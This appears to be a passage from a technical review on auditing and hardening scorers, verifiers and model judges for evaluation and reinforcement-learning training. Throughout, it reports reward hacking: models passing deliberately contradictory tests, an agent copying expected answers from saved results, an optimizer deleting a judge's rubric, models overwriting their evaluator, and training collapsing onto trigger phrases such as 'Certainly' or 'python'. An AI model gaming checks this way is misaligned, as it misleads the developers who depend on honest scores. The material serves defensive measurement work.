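| A stock phrase with no answer | A judge that rewards the appearance of reasoning |
| A list of every possible answer | A search for the reference anywhere in the text |
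| The right answer preceded by "not" | Matching that ignores negation |
| A good output with its key number changed | Tests that miss the error, or an average that hides it |
| Text in the wrong format | A default score for outputs the program can't read |

Software can generate thousands of such outputs, a technique called fuzzing. In Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*... 

An audit starts with tasks whose answers the developer knows. A program alters correct outputs in predefined ways, such as repeating a key in structured data or adding a contradictory final answer. The audited scorer and a stricter one then grade the same outputs, and a person reads those that only the audited scorer accepts. After each fix to the scorer, the developer repeats the audit with new alterations.

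Ray tried this on three checkers with planted bugs. They accepted 83.2% of wrong mathematics answers, 86.9% of wrong tool calls and 55.7% of wrong programs, while the stricter versions accepted none. We can learn little about real checkers from these rates, but they show which repairs matter. Requiring a marked final answer reduced the mathematics rate from 83% to 23%, checking for contradictions changed nothing, and a tighter numerical tolerance brought the rate to zero. A search guided only by the reward found an exploit within two attempts in 94 of 100 mathematics trials, although it chose from a fixed set of ready-made outputs.

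Ray also tested existing software. Math-Verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong cases, all of which had the correct number in the text but no marked final answer. A schema validator accepted none of 80 bad tool calls, but only because it couldn't read any of them. An audit should therefore count unreadable outputs separately from rejections.

The attacks used to audit a model judge should change over time. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that researchers retrained to resist the phrases that had fooled it. Another search found new phrases that fooled the retrained judge 8.75% to 31% of the time. The report on the scorer should include attack success rates, but the pass-rate correction should instead use error rates on ordinary outputs.

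### Planting cases that no honest system can pass

Attacking a scorer tests only the scorer, while a planted case also tests whether the model can reach the answers or tamper with the grading. For example, in *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed the tests of existing programming tasks to contradict the task descriptions. They told the models to follow the description and leave the tests alone, so any pass meant the model had broken the rules. GPT-5 passed 76% of one set of altered SWE-bench tasks. Hiding the tests reduced such passes to nearly zero.

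Planted cases need checking too. Zhong and colleagues ran the known correct patch and an empty patch against every altered SWE-bench test and removed the cases that either patch passed, 8.8% of one set and 3.4% of the other. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) still had to exclude 54 of 348 tasks from one set and 66 of 348 from the other because their altered test files were broken; some didn't compile, for example. The earlier screening would miss this fault because every patch fails when the test file doesn't run. A better screen would confirm that the correct patch fails only the altered test and still passes the others.

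### A field report

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes failures from several months of running software in which one language model rewrote another's instructions and kept the versions that scored best. Nine of the ten test suites covered contracts and compliance, and the tenth covered code quality. The paper's percentages are rough because most suites had fewer than 20 cases, each result came from a single run, and all the models belonged to one family.

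In one early version, the model being tuned was itself a judge that rated code from 1 to 5. Its ratings differed from the reference ratings by 0.96 points on average. The optimizer replaced the rubric with a placeholder, and the judge began writing prose without ratings. When the scoring program found no rating, it recorded a 3, so every item received a 3. The average error fell to 0.92, so the optimizer selected the version with no rubric.

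A constant score can beat a judge this way whenever the judge is too generous. If the reference ratings are 2, 3 and 4 and the judge gives 4, 4 and 5, the judge's average error is 1.33, while a constant 3 has an average error of 0.67. The scoring program should have reported an error instead of filling in a number. A comparison with a constant score would have shown how little the original judge added.

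In another example, an agent passed all 47 cases in a contract suite by copying the expected answers from saved results of earlier runs, which it had found on its computer. With those files and its file tools removed, it passed 68.1%. A faulty case exposed the copying. Its expected answer was that a period in a standard preamble was a fatal violation. No honest reading of the contract would produce that answer, so a perfect score meant that something was wrong. Wahi now plants one such case in each suite. An agent that recognized the planted case could fail it on purpose, so a score below 100% doesn't prove that a run was honest.

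A third failure came from tuning a judge on too few examples. Its ratings matched the labels exactly for 80% of the 15 code directories used for tuning but for only 51.9% of all 54. If the 54 include those 15, the judge matched about 16 of the other 39, or 41%. Overfitting may not explain the whole drop, because engineers rated 15 directories and a model calibrated on their ratings labeled the other 39. Either way, the developer needs human labels that weren't used for tuning.

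Wahi's main remedy is to prevent a judge's approval from overriding a rejection by simple programs. These programs first check each proposed change, for example to confirm that the instructions still produce the required output format. If a change passes these checks and the judge approves it, the system reruns the test suite and undoes the change if the pass rate falls.

Wahi counts 13 rejections or reversals in about 50 rounds. Six were changes that the judge had approved but that lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. The count also includes the deleted rubric, although Wahi writes elsewhere that only a person's review caught the deletion. Two other rejections came from a limit on new examples that was stricter than the limit in the optimizer's instructions. A program with the final say therefore also needs an audit of its false negatives.

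### What to report about a scorer

Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting protocol for verifiers used in training, and most of it applies to measurement too. The table fills in the main items for the running example; the attack and review results are invented. The corrected pass rate follows Fiedler's advice to state whether a result is corrected and how.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Scorer | Name, version, prompt and answer-extraction settings |
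| Source of labeled outputs | The model being scored, one output per prompt |
| False positive rate | 10% (7% to 15%), from 200 bad outputs |
| False negative rate | 5% (3% to 9%), from 200 good outputs |
| J | 0.85 (0.80 to 0.90) |
| Outputs with no valid verdict | 3 of 1,000 |
| Pass rate | 27% reported, 20% corrected (15% to 25%) |
| Attacks | Accepted 0 of 400 empty outputs and 12 of 400 with a changed number |
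| Reference answers | Reviewed 100, corrected 2 |
| Released data | Outputs, verdicts, labels and code |

For a training run, the protocol also includes error rates at the start and end, and comparisons with random and format-only rewards. If a different scorer grades the finished model, that scorer needs its own entry. Releasing the individual verdicts lets other researchers recalculate the pass rate if someone later finds a faulty reference or a new way to fool the scorer.

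## Selecting and training against an imperfect scorer

An audit measures a scorer's errors on outputs chosen without regard to their scores. Selection and training both search for high-scoring outputs, so they also find outputs that the scorer has mistakenly scored too high.

### The ceiling on selection

Suppose 10% of a model's answers to a question are correct, and a verifier accepts every correct answer and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it accepts 100 correct ones and 45 wrong ones, so a random accepted answer is right 69% of the time. Drawing more answers makes it more likely that at least one passes, but it doesn't make an accepted answer more likely to be right.

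A scorer that gives grades allows the developer to set a stricter threshold. Its ROC curve plots the share of correct answers it accepts against the share of wrong answers it accepts, for every possible threshold. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, prove that with unlimited samples only the strict end of this curve matters, where the false positive rate is close to zero:

ceiling = s·x / (s·x + 1 − x)

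Here x is the share of answers that are correct, and s is the slope of the curve at its strict end, which is the ratio of a correct answer's chance of getting a top score to a wrong answer's. For the verifier above, s is 1/0.05, or 20, which gives 69% again. If some correct answers score higher than every wrong one, the ceiling is 100%.

A strict verifier might accept only 40% of correct answers but just 0.5% of wrong ones. On a labeled sample, it scores far worse than the lenient verifier, with a J of 0.40 against 0.95. The table shows how often the final answer is right if the system submits a random accepted answer, or any answer if none is accepted.

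| Answers drawn | Lenient verifier | Strict verifier | Perfect verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 55% | 37% | 65% |
| 20 | 66% | 56% | 88% |
| 50 | 69% | 81% | 99% |
| 100 | 69% | 89% | 100% |

A developer who tested both verifiers with 10 answers would pick the lenient one, which is the wrong choice for 50. Dorner and colleagues prove that results with few samples generally can't predict results with many. When they had two Qwen models verify answers to grade-school mathematics problems, the models did equally well with few samples, but the larger one did better with more. Measuring the strict end of the curve directly takes many labels, because the strict verifier accepts only about one in 200 wrong answers.

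More samples can even do harm if a wrong answer is worse than no answer. On a question the model can never solve, the lenient verifier has a 40% chance of accepting at least one of 10 wrong answers and a 92% chance of accepting at least one of 50. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* accounts for this harm and finds that the best number of attempts is often below 10.

Drawing more samples can also reduce success if the highest scores go mostly to bad outputs, as when a judge gives its top grade to a flattering non-answer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), using one learned reward model as the oracle for another. Moya and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that the loss in true quality grows as optimization gets stronger.

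### Why random errors slow training

In training, the model learns from the difference between the rewards for correct and wrong outputs. If the verifier's errors are random, a correct output receives an average reward of 1 minus the false negative rate, and a wrong one receives an average reward equal to the false positive rate. The difference between these averages is J. The training program also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, so Rad and colleagues give the average gap between the normalized scores of correct and wrong outputs as J/σ. With 20% of outputs correct, the gap is 2.5 for a perfect verifier and 1.9 for one with a 10% false positive rate and a 5% false negative rate.

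In their mathematical model, the share of correct outputs rises towards 100% when J is positive, drifts when J is zero and falls towards zero when J is negative. A J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps needed. When they trained a small Qwen model to write Python, accuracy rose with a positive J and fell with a negative one, as predicted. The model being trained must occasionally produce a correct output, or training has nothing to reinforce.

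Dorner and colleagues prove that training on accept-or-reject verdicts, with a vanishing penalty for departing from the original model, leads to the same mix of answers as sampling until one passes. Training therefore has the same ceiling as selection, which is 69% correct for the lenient verifier, whereas the earlier result predicts eventual perfection. The two results differ because they assume different kinds of error. If the verifier accepts each wrong answer by chance 5% of the time, a wrong answer earns 0.05 on average and a correct one earns 1, so training drives out the wrong answers. If the same 5% of wrong answers pass every time, each earns as much as a correct answer, so the reward does not favor the correct ones.

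Egashira and colleagues tested both kinds of error on decimal sums. Before training, the two models got about 21% and 16% of the sums right. The table shows their accuracy after training.

| Error built into the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random half of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
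| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Accepting half of all wrong answers at random cost the Qwen model only 3.4 points, while accepting one word destroyed its arithmetic.

Random errors still lower the final score when training stops after a fixed number of steps. Gupta and Joshi report that the model in Rad and colleagues' Python experiments scored 20.8 with a clean verifier. With a J of 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, so false positives lowered the score more at equal J. In the table, false positives also hurt the Qwen model more than false negatives did, but they hurt the OLMo model less. Arunkumar and colleagues also cite a study of grade-school mathematics in which random false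 negatives did more damage.

The formula J/σ suggests an explanation. If J is 0.85 and the model is right 20% of the time, the gap is 1.8 when all the scorer's errors are false positives and 2.3 when they are all false negatives. The two figures swap for a model that is right 80% of the time. Random false positives should therefore slow a model more than random false negatives while it is mostly wrong, and less once it is mostly right. The stronger reason to worry about false positives is that a model can learn to produce wrong answers that the scorer accepts.

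### Which false positives take over

To find out why some triggers are harmless and others ruinous, Egashira and colleagues trained OLMo in 51 runs, each with a verifier that accepted any output containing a different three-word phrase. Before training, they measured how common each phrase was and whether outputs containing it scored above or below average, using the normalized scores a perfect verifier would give. Four of the runs show the pattern.

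| Phrase | Share of outputs at the start | Average true score of those outputs | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |

A common phrase that accompanies bad work leads to collapse. With "reason step by", the model ended up repeating the prompt instead of answering. A rarer phrase that accompanies equally bad work tends to disappear as the model learns to do the sums. Phrases that accompany good work spread along with it, until nearly every output passes and the model stops improving. This happened with "Certainly", because the model opened with the word and then mostly did the sum correctly.

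The trigger's reliability also matters. When "python" earned the reward only 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the models never exploited it, and training was nearly as good as with a clean verifier, likely because solving the tasks properly soon earned more reward than using the trigger.

The verifier's initial error rate was a poor predictor of these results. A verifier that accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer stalled training. One that accepted them on only one side passed half the range of wrong answers but led to worse results, apparently because it pushed the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate. The starting model also matters. The verifier that ruined the other two models didn't harm an instruction-tuned Qwen model, because that model never wrote "python" during training.

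Occasionally using a perfect verifier helped, but how often it was needed depended on the fault. Using one at every tenth step let a stalled run progress slowly, while preventing the collapse required one at every second step. Even then, the trigger usually persisted because the models learned to combine it with correct working.

Verifiers with natural faults produce the same range of outcomes. Some models have collapsed into writing gibberish that a reviewing model accepted, and others into repeating stock phrases that a judge rewarded. Zhang's leaky programming tests were at the harmless end of the range. Gupta and Joshi report that these tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.20.

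A model can also learn to cheat before it is trained against the scorer. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), Khalifa and colleagues let models overwrite the program that tested their answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, six models had first learned from another model's worked examples, only 1.2% of which contained this kind of cheating. Two of the six, both from the Qwen family, began to cheat within 100 training steps, and their true performance collapsed. Without the examples, two of eight models learned to cheat, and their true performance stalled. Keeping only the examples whose work was actually correct removed the cheating that models had learned from them.

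### Why studies of noisy rewards disagree

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems and deliberately corrupted the test results. The model scored 0.890 with a clean verifier, stayed within one point of that with up to 20% noise, and stayed within about two points with 30% noise. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that models trained on wrong reference answers were 8% to 10% worse at mathematics than models trained on clean ones.

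Plesner and colleagues' noise was unusually mild. It reversed every test result for a whole group of outputs, so the best output got the lowest score and the worst got the highest. If 20% of groups are reversed, they cancel out another 20%, which leaves 60% of the learning signal on average. The program also chose the groups again each time, so no problem stayed reversed. Flipping 10% of individual outputs or tests lowered the best score from 0.900 to between 0.85 and 0.87, while reversing 10% of groups lowered it only to 0.891.

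The results are also less certain than the title suggests. There were only 90 test problems, and the 95% interval for the effect of 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. A penalty for leaving out the code block had no noise added, so the model always had some clean feedback. Gupta and Joshi cite the paper as advising developers to put precision first, but the paper's revised version states that the experiments can't establish such a preference.

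A wrong reference answer causes the same mistake every time the question appears, so J is negative for that question even if it is high on average. Zhu and Kang took their wrong references from a model's own mistakes, so a similar model is likely to give the same answers. Gupta and Joshi report that the damage grew from 1.5 points with 10% wrong references to 9.8 points with 100%. Zhu and Kang also found correct answers in the supposedly all-wrong data that had given earlier studies good results. On database queries, real annotation errors lowered accuracy by 5% to 12%.

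Both studies can therefore be right. A developer can tolerate a fair amount of error that changes from one attempt to the next, but should fix errors that repeat. How much error is tolerable also varies between models. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which a Qwen model scored 72.0% on MATH-500 after training with the rewards for 40% of questions flipped, compared with 75.9% without flips. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped, although rewards with a J of 0.4 should only have slowed its learning.

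Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with model judges, whose errors do repeat. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the trained model peaked at 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 by step 39, then fell to 0.652 while the judge's reward kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct work, but the smaller one had lower precision.

### Predicting the failure and correcting it

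Two papers from autumn 2026 address what a developer can do about exploitable errors. Arunkumar and colleagues looked for a test that predicts how training will fail. They used authorization policies, which allow or block a request based on ten of its features. Only 124,416 requests are possible, so a program can work out exactly which features determine each decision. A small model had to explain decisions by citing those features, and the program scored every explanation, even when a faulty verifier supplied the reward.

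Training with the exact program raised the true score from 0.731 to 0.871. One faulty verifier rewarded explanations whose cited features were enough to settle the decision. Citing almost every feature always meets that test, so the model padded its explanations, in one case citing eight features when three mattered. The verifier's reward reached 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667. Another verifier checked only whether the explanation gave the right decision. Nearly every output passed immediately, so 137 of the 150 training steps produced no learning.

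Before training, the researchers gave each verifier pairs of explanations of known quality and measured its selection error, which is how often it prefers the worse one. The verifier that invited padding had a selection error of 0.208, and one with heavy random noise had 0.308. The noise only diluted the training, however, so selection error alone doesn't show which verifier is more dangerous. The audit therefore also records whether a verifier tends to score too high or too low. These two measurements, with a short trial to see how often all outputs get the same reward, predicted the type of failure but not its size, which varied between replications. The verifier that invited padding did damage in all ten replication runs, and the damage was clear in seven.

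To correct errors during training, Moya and colleagues add audits, which are true labels for some accepted outputs, because the training record alone doesn't show which accepted outputs are wrong. Each update then also lowers the probability of the audited wrong outputs. The method removes any part of this change that would alter the overall acceptance rate, so in the idealized mathematics, probability taken from accepted errors goes to correct outputs.

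In the task used to test the method, a model replaces digits according to rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with those two right and the rest wrong. After ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of outputs, but 2.2% were correct. Auditing every accepted output raised correctness to 97.2%, and auditing a random quarter of them raised it to 95.2%.

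Auditing a quarter of the accepted outputs may not be enough in other settings. All the errors here came from copying a hint, so labeling some of them helped to suppress the others. This is less likely to happen when errors take many forms. Auditing a quarter also takes many labels, about 30,000 in a run with 128,000 outputs, most of them accepted. The method therefore suits tasks with an accurate automatic check that is too slow to run on every output.

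### Signs to watch during training

A developer who can't run that many audits can still detect trouble with fewer. For example, an oracle could score 100 of the accepted outputs every 50 steps. If 5 are wrong at first and 20 are wrong later, the increase is probably not due to chance. The oracle's scores should stay out of the reward, and the oracle should work differently from the training scorer, since a model that learns to fool one scorer may also fool a similar one. Both should score the same outputs. If the reward comes from training prompts and the oracle's score from test prompts, the two may differ only because the test prompts are harder.

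These checks need to continue for the whole run. In one of Moya and colleagues' simulations, 30% of accepted outputs were wrong at the start, and correctness rose and then fell. Gupta and Joshi describe models that tried to overwrite their evaluator early on, failed, and stopped trying, but later succeeded. In one case, the model ended up cheating in 99.9% of its outputs.

Outputs that suddenly become uniform are a sign of exploitation that is easier to detect. Gupta and Joshi report that 94% of one model's outputs became "Thought Process:" and that 5 of 10 training runs against another judge collapsed within about 170 steps, mostly into empty outputs. A program can track the share of outputs that are empty or begin with the same words, and the share of groups in which every output gets the same reward. Someone still has to read the outputs, because uniformity can be harmless. Rad and colleagues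 show that even with a perfect verifier, training concentrates on whichever correct approach was most common at the start. Some exploits also leave these measures unchanged. The padded explanations cited more features, but their word counts looked normal.

The developer should also remeasure the scorer's error rates on current outputs. In Egashira and colleagues' runs with near misses, the false positive rate rose to almost 100% by about step 50 of 500, so an audit from before training was soon out of date. A jump in reward is a good reason to repeat the audit early. If the audit finds an exploit, the developer can fix the verifier and restart from an earlier saved version that the oracle scored well. The developer should measure the final result on a fresh sample, because picking the best of many saved versions is also a form of selection.

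### How search changes the ranking

For measurement, the best scorer is usually the one with the lowest error rates on ordinary outputs. When a system searches for high scores, those error rates matter less than how hard it is to find a bad output that passes. Gupta and Joshi describe a checklist judge that was less accurate than specialized reward models on a standard benchmark but produced better models when used for training. They also describe a reward model that withstood deliberate attacks but failed once a model was trained against it.

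A judge still needs to meet a rough minimum accuracy. In another cited study, training with judges that were right 81% of the time or less made the model worse, while training with judges that were right at least 92% of the time improved it.

An answer-matching rule that rejects many correct answers can therefore be a better training reward than a judge with a higher J, if the rule's few false positives are hard for the model to find. A program that tests only a proxy, like the one that accepted lists of eastbound trains, should rank below a careful judge even if it never errs on ordinary outputs. The ranking can also change with the model being trained, because a stronger model may find scoring errors that a weaker one never reached. The best test before a long training run is to have the strongest available model search for false positives, and to repeat the search before training a stronger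 model.
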